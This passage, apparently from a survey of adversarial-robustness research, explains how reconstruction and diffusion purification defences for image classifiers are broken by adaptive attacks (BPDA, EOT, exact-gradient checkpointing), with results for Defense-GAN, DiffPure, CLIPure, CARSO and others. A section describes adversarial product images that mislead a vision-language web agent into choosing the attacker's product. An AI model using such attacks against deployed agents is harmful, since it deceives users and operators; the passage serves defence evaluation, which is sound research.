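The first technique is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence but computes gradients through a simpler stand-in for it. For a reconstruction defence there is an obvious stand-in. The model should return nearly the picture it received, so $g(x) \approx x$, and its derivative should be close to that of the identity function, which copies its input. The attacker therefore uses

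$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

At each step, the attacker cleans the current image with the actual defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to update the uncleaned image.

Any differentiable function that behaves like the defence may work as the stand-in, not only the identity. A U-Net trained to imitate the defence is a common choice. The attacker must still use the real defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack because each step goes in a slightly wrong direction.

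Random defences call for expectation over transformation (EOT). If $t$ is one random version of the defence, the attacker aims at the average result over all versions. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

In practice, the attacker averages the gradient over a few fresh draws at every step. With 20 draws, its random error is about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times smaller than with one.

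One of the nine papers defended a classifier by randomly resizing and padding each image. The defense's developers tested it with an attack that used a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They wrote that a larger attack would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new sizes and positions at every step of their attack and reduced accuracy to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

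BPDA and EOT can also be combined, as they were against image quilting. This reconstruction defence rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images, choosing the patches partly at random. Its developers thought hiding the random choices was crucial to its security. The combined attack made an ImageNet classifier protected by quilting give the attacker's chosen wrong label on every image.

The third technique suits defences that run a long optimisation loop. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the defence $g$ leaves unchanged, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker can then search over $z$ without differentiating the loop. Against Defense-GAN, $h$ is the defender's generator and $z$ is the latent code.

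### Signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is hiding its gradients:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
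- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successful attacks.

In each case, the attack with every advantage did worse, so something must have been wrong with it. For example, if an attacker with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed, the search must have got stuck.

In Defense-GAN's original tests, Samangouei and colleagues unrolled the search and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through it with no limit on L2 size. The attack fooled the weakest version of the system on only 30% of images and the strongest on fewer than 5%. Athalye and colleagues conclude that unrolling had ruined the gradients. They also reject the idea that a defence is more robust if attacks on it take longer to compute, so they count one that takes ten seconds to break as no more robust than one that takes a second.

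The five checks can't prove that a defence is robust. Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may miss some cases, and a weak attack can pass all five and still fail to find most of the adversarial examples.

### Defense-GAN falls from 96% to 3%

Samangouei and colleagues had reported an accuracy of about 96% for Defense-GAN on attacked MNIST digits. Athalye and colleagues first considered an ideal version, in which the search always finds the closest image the generator can produce. They looked for a latent code whose image is close to the original digit $x$ but gets the wrong label:

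$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ falls as the classifier moves towards a mistake. The attack starts from the code of the generated image nearest to $x$. It only has to differentiate through the generator once per step, so nothing vanishes or explodes, and 50,000 steps took less than a minute per digit.

The attack succeeded on every digit with an average L2 change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the same classifier without any defence. Adversarial examples therefore exist inside the generator's range for digits, as Ilyas and colleagues also found for faces. This undermines the idea behind the defence, and a better search wouldn't help.

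The real Defense-GAN resisted adversarial images made by its own generator because its search is imperfect. When it received such an image, $G(z)$, it usually found a slightly different code and returned a slightly different image. The attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so its images probably lay just across a boundary between two classes, where a small shift could restore the right label.

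Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA with the identity as the stand-in, and this brought accuracy down to 55%. The largest L2 change was about 4.0. (They give it as 0.0051 per pixel, having divided by the 784 pixels.)

The identity function approximates this defence rather poorly, because an attacker who follows the classifier's gradient uses much of the L2 budget on changes that the generator can't produce and the search removes. In the earlier example of a flat range with 100 of the 784 dimensions, a gradient unrelated to the range would give the attack only about 36% of the effect it would have if every change lay within the range. This may partly explain why BPDA stopped at 55%.

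Carlini presented the remaining 55% as an open challenge in a talk in 2018. Ilyas and colleagues, who had developed the similar Invert-and-Classify defence, answered it with what they call the overpowered attack. It searches the generator's range, as in the attack on the ideal version, but prepares for the search's imprecision by adding random shifts:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\max_{i \neq y} Z(u)_i - Z(u)_y\Big], \qquad u = G(z) + \sigma\,\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}, \qquad \|G(z) - x\|_2 \le 4.0.$$

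Here $Z(u)_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$, $y$ is the true class, $\tau$ is Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the shift. At each step the attack averages over 100 shifts, so it favours images that stay misclassified when shifted slightly in any direction. An imprecise search is least likely to repair these images. This is EOT again, but the randomness now represents the defender's errors as well as the random starting points.

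Accuracy on the MNIST test set fell to 3% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and the same budget as the BPDA attack. The reconstruction search used the same settings as Athalye and colleagues, which were very thorough, with 20,000 steps from each of 20 starts. The reconstructions varied much more from run to run at the 200 steps and ten starts that Samangouei and colleagues recommend. Ilyas and colleagues tried six larger values of $\sigma$ for each image, from 1 to 3.5, and accuracy fell to 5%.

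The name "overpowered" comes from the more general attack on pairs of generated images. Suppose an attacked image is within $\epsilon$ of a real one, and the search returns a reconstruction within $\eta$ of each. By the triangle inequality, the two reconstructions are at most $2\eta + \epsilon$ apart. The overpowered attacker can choose any two generated images that close together, even if neither resembles a real image, and so has at least as much power as anyone attacking the actual system. If even this attacker couldn't change the label, the defence would be safe whichever reconstructions the search returned within those distances, but on faces the attacker often could.

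The MNIST test allowed an L2 change of up to 4.0, which is nearly three times the average needed to fool the undefended classifier and close to the size that Mądry and colleagues thought could confuse a person. Some of the successful attacks may therefore have produced digits that a person would hesitate to identify. They still count against the original claim, because Samangouei and colleagues had reported that even unlimited changes mostly failed.

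### PixelDefend falls from 46% to 9%

The identity function approximated PixelDefend much better, because PixelDefend's output always stays close to its input. BPDA also let Athalye and colleagues avoid the unrolling that Song and colleagues had tried without success. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, the BPDA attack reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% that Song and colleagues had reported.

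They used a newer version of the PixelCNN image model because a trained copy was available, so the system wasn't identical to the original. This seems unlikely to account for the difference.

### Why diffusion purifiers held out longer

DiffPure combines randomness with a loop of denoising steps, about 100 on CIFAR-10. The steps are differentiable, so in principle an attacker can compute the gradient exactly. But standard software keeps the intermediate results of every network pass until it has computed the gradient, and these may not fit in a graphics processor's memory.

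Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards from the final image. This method needs little memory, but in practice it gives only an approximate gradient. DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 70.6% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) argue that such approximations weakened the early attacks and made diffusion purifiers look more robust than they are.

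Lee and Kim reached a similar conclusion in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). They saved memory by attacking through fewer denoising steps, and Räber and colleagues credit them with defeating DiffPure. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, Lee and Kim measured 75.5% accuracy for DiffPure on clean images and 38.7% under ten steps of PGD. Their own improved purifier scored 66.2% on clean images and 42.2% under attack.

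Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested the improved purifier only with the attack that had broken DiffPure and didn't design a new one for it. When Räber and colleagues ran a small test using PGD with a budget of 8/255, the improved purifier's accuracy was about 20%. That budget is twice as large as Lee and Kim's, so the result isn't directly comparable with theirs.

#### Exact gradients

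MEFA computes the exact gradient by trading time for memory, a technique called gradient checkpointing. While the defence runs, the attacker saves only the image after each step and the random noise used in that step. To compute the gradient, the attacker loads the last saved image, repeats a single step, differentiates it, and discards the intermediate results before moving to the step before:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \Big(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}.$$

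With checkpointing, the graphics processor only needs to hold the intermediate results of one step at a time. Each step runs twice, so the attack takes about twice as long. Earlier attacks on purifiers had also used checkpointing, but Du and colleagues report finding and fixing faults in those implementations.

They tested three purifiers on 510 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. The first was DiffPure, and the second, from Blau and colleagues, uses a diffusion model with discrete noise levels. The third uses an energy-based model, a network that gives lower values to more natural images, and changes the picture in 1,500 small, noisy steps towards lower values. The BPDA attack and the exact attack both took 100 steps and averaged gradients over 20 draws. For the accuracies below, they averaged the classifier's output over 50 cleaned copies of each image.

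| Purifier | Clean accuracy | BPDA with the identity | PGD with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size gave nearly the same result for DiffPure, 42.7%. The energy-based defence fared worst. Hill, who helped develop MEFA, had also helped develop that defence. In the work that introduced it, its accuracy under BPDA was 54.9%. Du and colleagues had to retrain its model with smoother components for the exact attack to work properly, but when they tested the original model with BPDA, its accuracy was similar, at 53.5%.

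BPDA did so badly here because it replaces the denoiser's gradient with the identity, which doesn't reflect that the denoiser removes some perturbations more than others. In the earlier two-direction example, DiffPure leaves most of a perturbation along one direction and almost none along the other. An attacker with the exact gradient can concentrate on the first direction, but an attacker using the identity treats both alike. PurSAMERE's accuracy could also fall under an attack with the exact gradient, since its tests relied on the identity too.

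Against perturbations of up to 4/255 on ImageNet, Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure kept 40.9% accuracy with a ResNet-50 and 44.4% with a wider network. Attacks using exact gradients reduced accuracy to 22% and 34%, respectively, though these tests used only 100 images.

DiffPure is still far more robust than an undefended classifier, whose accuracy this kind of attack usually reduces to 0%. With an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it kept 77.7% accuracy even against attacks that used exact gradients. But its 42% accuracy at 8/255 is slightly below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The two tests used different classifiers and attacks, so the comparison is rough.

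The purifier's training data also affects robustness. Du and colleagues cleaned CIFAR-10 images with a discrete diffusion model trained on photographs of food. Accuracy was 82.7% on unattacked images but only 7.7% under the exact attack. With a model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, accuracy under that attack was 37.9%, slightly higher than with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

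#### How many times to clean each image

Random defences are also difficult to score because the same attacked image may get the right label after one cleaning and the wrong one after the next. Du and colleagues ran three trials of DiffPure on the same 60 images. Accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% when they cleaned each attacked image once, but ranged only from 55.0% to 58.3% when they averaged over 50 cleanings.

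Scoring can also make a defence look too weak. If an attacker tries many images and counts the first one that fools the classifier, the success may be due to an unlucky draw of the defence's random noise and may not recur. DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, was reported to reduce DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and scored each image over 50 cleanings, accuracy was 61.6%, so some of DiffAttack's apparent strength came from how it counted successes.

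Exact attacks on long purifiers are still slow. According to Du and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD can take several days on DiffPure or the energy-based defence. A defender without that much computing time will be tempted to report results from an approximate attack, which, judging by these results, could double the measured accuracy.

### One missing setting in CLIPure

CLIPure, which cleans CLIP's embeddings instead of pixels, is an example of how easily an evaluation can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues originally reported that one version, CLIPure-Cos, had 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with a budget of 8/255, but they explain in a revised version of their paper that this was an error.

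CLIPure takes gradient steps to make an embedding look more natural. An attack has to differentiate through those steps, which means taking the derivative of a gradient. The software used for the attack does this only if the programmer sets the create_graph option to true, and the option was off. The program still ran without errors, but it treated each cleaning step as a fixed shift that did not depend on the image, so the attack received a misleading gradient.

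The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help the attack. It reduced CLIPure-Cos's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%. Over 13 datasets, CLIPure-Cos averaged 3.6%, the same as CLIP with no defence.

CLIPure-Cos had hardly changed the images' embeddings, which explains why clean accuracy was so high. Each step is at right angles to the current embedding, because the gradient of a cosine similarity always is. The step size was so large that the embedding swung back and forth, and Zhang and colleagues found that after ten steps it pointed in roughly its original direction.

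The other version, CLIPure-Diff, which uses a diffusion model, did much better under the Square Attack, with 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 59% on average. But when Zhang and colleagues applied BPDA, its accuracy fell to 0.1%, so the Square Attack alone would have made it look like a much stronger defence than it is. Using the identity in place of the true gradient was enough to break CLIPure-Diff but nearly useless against DiffPure, so an evaluator can't rely on any single substitute.

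One of the five warning signs had been present from the start. On a dataset of car photographs, CLIPure-Diff had seemed more robust at a budget of 4/255 than at 2/255, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the randomness of the diffusion model. The appendix is the best place to start reading the revised paper, because the abstract and main tables still give the old figures, and one table still lists 94.6% for CLIPure-Diff under BPDA. The correction may also contain a mistake. The two adversarially trained versions of CLIP that it compares with CLIPure have identical clean accuracies on all 13 datasets, which is very unlikely for separately trained networks.

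### Realistic compression and the checks for masking

The best evidence that some reconstructions really are hard to attack comes from CRDR, a compression network that Räber and colleagues tested at high and low realism. After 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, CRDR kept 31% of its clean accuracy at high realism and 17% at low realism, so the high-realism setting's higher clean accuracy doesn't fully explain its advantage.

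Räber and colleagues made several checks to see whether realism was only hiding the gradients. They compared the true gradient with stand-ins, using attacks of ten steps at 4/255:

| Compression network | True gradient | Identity | U-Net trained as an imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior shows clear gradient masking, but against CRDR the true gradient worked best of the three. Attacking with the gradient from a different realism setting lowered CRDR's accuracy only to 34.5%.

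They also raised the perturbation budget to 16/255, where 400 steps of PGD reduced the realistic CRDR to 1.3%, so the attack could still succeed with larger perturbations. They then measured how much the loss varied around attacked images. It was about as uneven with high realism as with low, so realism doesn't appear to make the gradients harder to follow. However, the loss was far more uneven at both settings than for the bare classifier, and at 16/255 the U-Net's gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, so some gradient masking is likely at both settings.

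The same group had found that compressing an image repeatedly seemed to make classifiers more robust. They later re-examined this and concluded that most of the effect came from masking, because accuracy dropped sharply when the attack went through fewer rounds of compression than the defence used.

CRDR processes 100 images in about 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier takes more than an hour. This speed makes it practical to attack CRDR with hundreds of steps, so its accuracy of 19.2% after 400 steps at 4/255 is better tested than many higher figures for diffusion purifiers.

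### Purifiers on web pages that AI agents read

Almost all of these tests use small pictures or single photographs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), by Lin, Guo and colleagues (not the group that developed InvGAN), tested purifiers in front of an AI agent that reads whole web pages. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes both images and text. On each page of a mock web shop, it had to choose a requested product from among five. The attacker could change only the photograph of one wrong product, and succeeded if the agent chose that product. In a second task, the agent answered questions about photographs containing text.

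The attacks on the shop used a perturbation budget of 64/255, large enough to be easily visible. Lin and colleagues chose it because real websites shrink and compress pictures, which may remove faint perturbations. Two people could still identify the altered products just as well as the originals.

Diffusion models usually work at a fixed size, here 256 by 256 pixels, and existing purifiers shrink the input to fit. Lin and colleagues instead cut each page or photograph into overlapping tiles of that size, cleaned them separately and blended them. They mainly tested a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise to the parts of the picture that the model attends to most. Their faster version, DC-4, needs four network passes per tile.

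On clean photographs of text, shrinking lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points, while DC-4 at full resolution lowered it by 4.0. In the shop, the drops were 16.5 and 3.0 points. But DC-4's smaller drop on text came from cleaning each photograph 20 times and taking a vote, with each cleaning taking about 1.4 seconds. Averaging only four cleanings lowered accuracy by 10.8 points.

The table gives results for the shop. Lin and colleagues call their weaker attacker "grey-box", but it would usually be called oblivious because it doesn't know about the purifier. The adaptive attacker knows the defence and attacks each page through it, using checkpointing to get exact gradients through the denoiser and BPDA to approximate them through JPEG compression. Accuracy is the share of 60 attacked pages on which the agent still chose correctly.

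| Defence | Clean cost, in points | Oblivious attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise in the background | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| One noise level everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise only | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

Against both attackers, the diffusion purifiers did much better than simple methods with similar losses on clean images. Choosing where to add noise made little difference. When Lin and colleagues removed the part of DC-4 that picks out important regions, accuracy against the oblivious attacker fell by only 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Leaving the rest of the page unaltered didn't help either, because nearly all the loss on clean images came from altering the product photographs, which were also the part the attacker changed.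 A second purifier, SSNI, estimates from the image how much noise to add. It added too little because the attacker's smooth, visible changes looked like ordinary content.

Lin and colleagues describe the adaptive results for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds, and their checks support the caution. The main attack ran for only 60 steps and averaged over two noise draws per step. They extended it to 180 steps with a restart on 20 pages, where the purifiers had done much better than in the main test. The longer attack lowered DC-4's accuracy by only 2.5 points, but it lowered the accuracy of the purifier with one noise level by 15.

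Another check varied the attacker's budget on ten pages. DC-4's accuracy rose from 70% to 75% as the budget tripled from 8/255 to 24/255, and it was still 30% at 128/255. One of the five warning signs is that a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. Ten pages are too few to be sure, and even a perfect attack might sometimes fail because the attacker controls only one of the five photographs. Neither check covered the version with more background noise, which had the highest accuracy in the adaptive test, at 80.8%.

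## Combining reconstruction with robust training and with provable guarantees

Under attacks with exact gradients, DiffPure kept about 42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly less than an adversarially trained classifier from 2018. A defender could combine reconstruction with robust training by putting a reconstruction model in front of a robust classifier or by training the reconstruction model against attacks. A fair test compares the combination with the robust classifier alone.

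Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest loss on the worst permitted version of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

At each step, the trainer approximates the inner maximum with an attack such as PGD, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

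### How good the robust classifier is by itself

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. In April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 entry had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest entries in this category date from 2024.

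Part of the improvement comes from adding generated images to the data used for adversarial training, which requires no extra computation when the classifier is in use. The leading classifier trained on 300 million generated images, and most of the other top entries also used millions. One training method scored 57.1% without generated images and 67.7% with 20 million of them, though the two networks differed somewhat in size.

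Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary classifiers and found average losses of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used an ordinary classifier of a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the same design. In Chen and Lu's tests, DiffPure lost about 7, 20 and 11 points on the same datasets, so leaving the classifier unchanged didn't reduce the loss of clean accuracy overall.

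The RobustBench leaderboard, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no random numbers and run no optimisation loop, with an exception for methods that have provable guarantees. *RobustBench* argues that defences outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Defense-GAN, PixelDefend and DiffPure aren't on the leaderboard, and its rules would exclude them. A one-pass autoencoder with no random step could qualify.

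### Training on pairs of generated images

Song and colleagues reported that PixelDefend greatly helped a classifier trained on FGSM images, but in 2018 Athalye and colleagues found that it added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues used a generator to train the classifier instead of to clean its inputs. Their overpowered attack finds two similar generated images that the classifier treats differently. The Robust Manifold Defense trains the classifier to treat them alike:

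$$\min_\theta \; \mu \max_{z,\,z'} L\big(f_\theta(G(z)),\, f_\theta(G(z'))\big) + (1 - \mu)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\, f_\theta(x_i)\big),$$

where $\|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + 2\epsilon$. The weight $\mu$ balances the two goals, $\epsilon$ is the attack budget, and $\eta$ is the largest distance from a real image to the nearest generated one.

The distance limit comes from the triangle inequality, as in the overpowered attack. It is larger by $\epsilon$ than in that attack because an attacked image may lie up to $\eta + \epsilon$ from the nearest generated image. A poor generator has a large $\eta$, so the classifier must ignore differences that may matter.

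For MNIST, they started with an adversarially trained network and used a VAE's decoder as the generator. They found 50 pairs, took one small training step to make the predictions within each pair agree, and ran five more epochs of ordinary adversarial training. They repeated this about ten times. Using the pairs too often made the network learn quirks of the generator, and its accuracy on real digits could fall to chance.

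The table gives accuracy under 40 steps of white-box PGD. TRADES is a version of adversarial training that balances robustness against clean accuracy. All three networks were trained against perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 1.5.

| Training method | L2 budget 1.5 | L2 budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| Robust Manifold Defense | 96.26% | 95.21% |

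Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the pairs reduce overfitting. Ordinary adversarial training could reach 100% accuracy on attacked training digits, while accuracy on attacked test digits levelled off at about 90%. Training on the pairs targets weaknesses that don't depend on any particular training digit.

The second column calls for caution. When the budget rose from 1.5 to 2.5, the other two networks lost 14 and 22 points, but this one lost only about one point, although it had never trained at the larger budget. When a larger budget barely helps the attacker, the attack may be failing for some reason other than the network's robustness. Increasing PGD to 100 steps changed little, but PGD still relies on gradients. An attack that uses no gradients would be a better check.

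They also trained a gender classifier on pairs of generated faces. Before training, 57% of the pairs that met the distance limit received different labels, and afterwards 22% did. The new classifier was also less confident about faces with features of both genders.

### Training the autoencoder against the whole system

HGD failed against informed attackers partly because it had trained only on attacks against the bare classifier. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, instead attacked the autoencoder and classifier together throughout training. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and only the autoencoder's weights $\phi$ change:

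$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(g_\phi(x + \delta)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(g_\phi(x),\, x\big)\Big].$$

The distance $D$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises changes to clean images. For MNIST, $\lambda$ was 0, so nothing in the loss required the output to resemble the input. The autoencoder then works much like extra layers at the front of a robust classifier.

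The table gives accuracy under white-box attacks on each complete system.

| System | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 98.3% | 1.3% | 83.3% | 9.7% |
| Adversarially trained autoencoder | 99.1% | 94.8% | 63.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 99.5% | 97.2% | 71.1% | 48.2% |

The new training did far better than HGD, but the robust classifier still beat it in every column, unsurprisingly, since the autoencoder has to work with a classifier that never learned to resist attacks. Both CIFAR-10 systems are also weak by the standards of other work. The undefended classifier had 89.2% clean accuracy, and adding the autoencoder lowered that by almost 26 points.

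A single autoencoder can protect several classifiers, whereas adversarial training has to be repeated for each new one. Li, Tian and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes 10 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. They trained an MNIST autoencoder with one convolutional classifier, then put it in front of three others without retraining it. Accuracy under white-box PGD was between 88.2% and 90.9%. With a classifier that had no convolutional layers, it was 71.8%, and clean accuracy fell to 79.7%. Training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised accuracy in that case to 85.4% under attack and 95.0% on clean images. They left the same experiment on CIFAR-10 for later work.

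### CARSO: rebuilding the image from a classifier's activations

*Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness* (2023) introduced CARSO, which combines an adversarially trained classifier with a purifier. The purifier is a conditional VAE, a VAE whose decoder receives extra information along with the random code. That information comes from the classifier's activations, the values its internal layers compute for the received image.

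During training, the developers attack the classifier, record its activations and train the VAE to produce the clean image. At test time, CARSO works as follows:

1. The classifier processes the received image, and CARSO collects the activations of 26 of its layers.
2. The decoder combines them with eight random codes to produce eight reconstructions.
3. The same classifier scores each reconstruction, and CARSO combines the scores into one answer.

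At test time, the decoder is conditioned on the classifier's activations rather than on the image itself. The CARSO paper argues that a perturbation grows as it passes through the classifier, so the activations describe it more fully than the pixels do. The activations can't contain more information than the image they come from, but that information may be easier for a network to use in this form.

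The table compares CARSO with its own classifier at a budget of 8/255. The attacks on CARSO went through the whole system and averaged gradients over 20 random draws. The last column shows robust accuracy when CARSO combines the eight sets of scores by averaging them. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Dataset | Classifier, clean | Classifier, attacked | CARSO, clean | CARSO, attacked | CARSO with averaging, attacked |
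|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 86.86% | 76.13% | 0.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 39.18% | 68.06% | 66.65% | 4.36% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% | 56.32% | 53.56% | – |

On CIFAR-10, CARSO raises accuracy under attack by 8.4 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.3 points. Its accuracy under attack is higher than that of the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard, but CARSO wasn't eligible for the leaderboard because it uses random numbers.

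#### Why the result is doubtful

The last column is the main reason for doubt. Averaging leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.88% on CIFAR-10, but removes nearly all the robustness. If $l_i^{\alpha}$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$ on reconstruction $\alpha$, CARSO's rule is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{\alpha=1}^{8} e^{\,l_i^{\alpha}}\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The developers' explanation is that $e^{l}$ can't fall below zero, so an attacker can't rule out the right class by making its score extremely low on one reconstruction.

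Another possibility is that the double exponential hides the gradient. Suppose one class scores 5 and another scores 1 on all eight reconstructions. Averaging the scores gives the leading class a probability of 98.2%, which leaves the attack a usable gradient. Under CARSO's rule, the two sums are about 1,187 and 22, so the second class has a probability of about $e^{-1166}$. A computer rounds this to zero, so the loss becomes flat.

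This calculation doesn't prove that CARSO's gradients vanish in practice. AutoAttack's automatic checks raised no warning about CARSO. When the developers combined the predictions by majority vote instead, the same checks found more than 99% of the gradients unusable. The developers then raised the budget to 0.95, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 4.7%, as it should when an attacker can replace almost the whole image. But gradients can be misleading without being zero, and success at that budget is little evidence that the attack is reliable at 8/255.

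A more direct test, which the paper doesn't report, would be to attack the version with averaging, then give the resulting images to CARSO with its own rule. If the images fooled the averaged system because the wrong class scored highest on most of the reconstructions, many would probably fool CARSO too.

Another of the developers' experiments adds to the doubt. They replaced the robust classifier throughout with an ordinary one that had no adversarial training, and the VAE was trained only against attacks on the classifier. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 73.14% on clean images and still 70.70% when the whole system was attacked. No other VAE defence has performed nearly as well against an informed attacker.

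*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found gradient masking in the original tests of a different defence, and a stronger adaptive attack lowered that defence's robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10. CARSO needs a similar test before its 76% can count as an improvement over adversarial training, although the 11% result isn't evidence about CARSO itself.

### An autoencoder inside adversarial training

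Li, Yin and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (2025), reverse the arrangement of the adversarially trained autoencoder. They first train an autoencoder $g$ on clean images and fix its weights. They then train the classifier on the autoencoder's output, using attacks that pass through both:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g(x + \delta)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

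For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder has three convolutional layers with three small filters each, about 250 parameters in total. It doesn't compress the image. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.75% | 82.34% |
| FGSM | 58.72% | 79.21% |
| PGD | 53.51% | 82.19% |
| AutoAttack | 48.45% | 82.20% |
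| AutoAttack computed on a separate ResNet-34 | 61.94% | 63.96% |

The table contains two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, which is reason to doubt the extraordinary gain of almost 34 points under AutoAttack. With the autoencoder in place, one-step FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD or AutoAttack does, and adversarial images made for a different network lower it further, to 64%.

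Li, Yin and colleagues write that the autoencoder "must remain undetected by the adversary", because an attacker who targeted it together with the classifier would greatly weaken it. The high figures therefore appear to come from attacks that don't take the autoencoder into account. The autoencoder raised accuracy by only two points against the attack from the separate ResNet-34, which doesn't depend on the defended system. Against an attack from another separate network, VGG-16, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 67.4% to 66.6%.

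One proposal is to train many autoencoders, choose one at random and keep the others in reserve. MagNet relied on the same idea, and Carlini and Wagner defeated it by training their own copies. Copying should be even easier for this proposal, because its autoencoders are tiny and train on public images.

The paper also reports 84.7% for the method under PGD and 46.8% for DiffPure under an attack designed for diffusion purifiers. The two attackers therefore have very different knowledge.

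### Adding noise and taking a vote

A better attack could lower any of these robust accuracies. Randomised smoothing provides a robust accuracy that no attack within a stated L2 distance can lower. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) trains the classifier on such images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) is again a reconstruction defence. It instead puts a denoiser $g$ in front of an existing classifier $f$, which can stay unchanged, so each vote is $f(g(x + n))$ with fresh noise $n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$.

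Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning label stays the same for every perturbation whose L2 size is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

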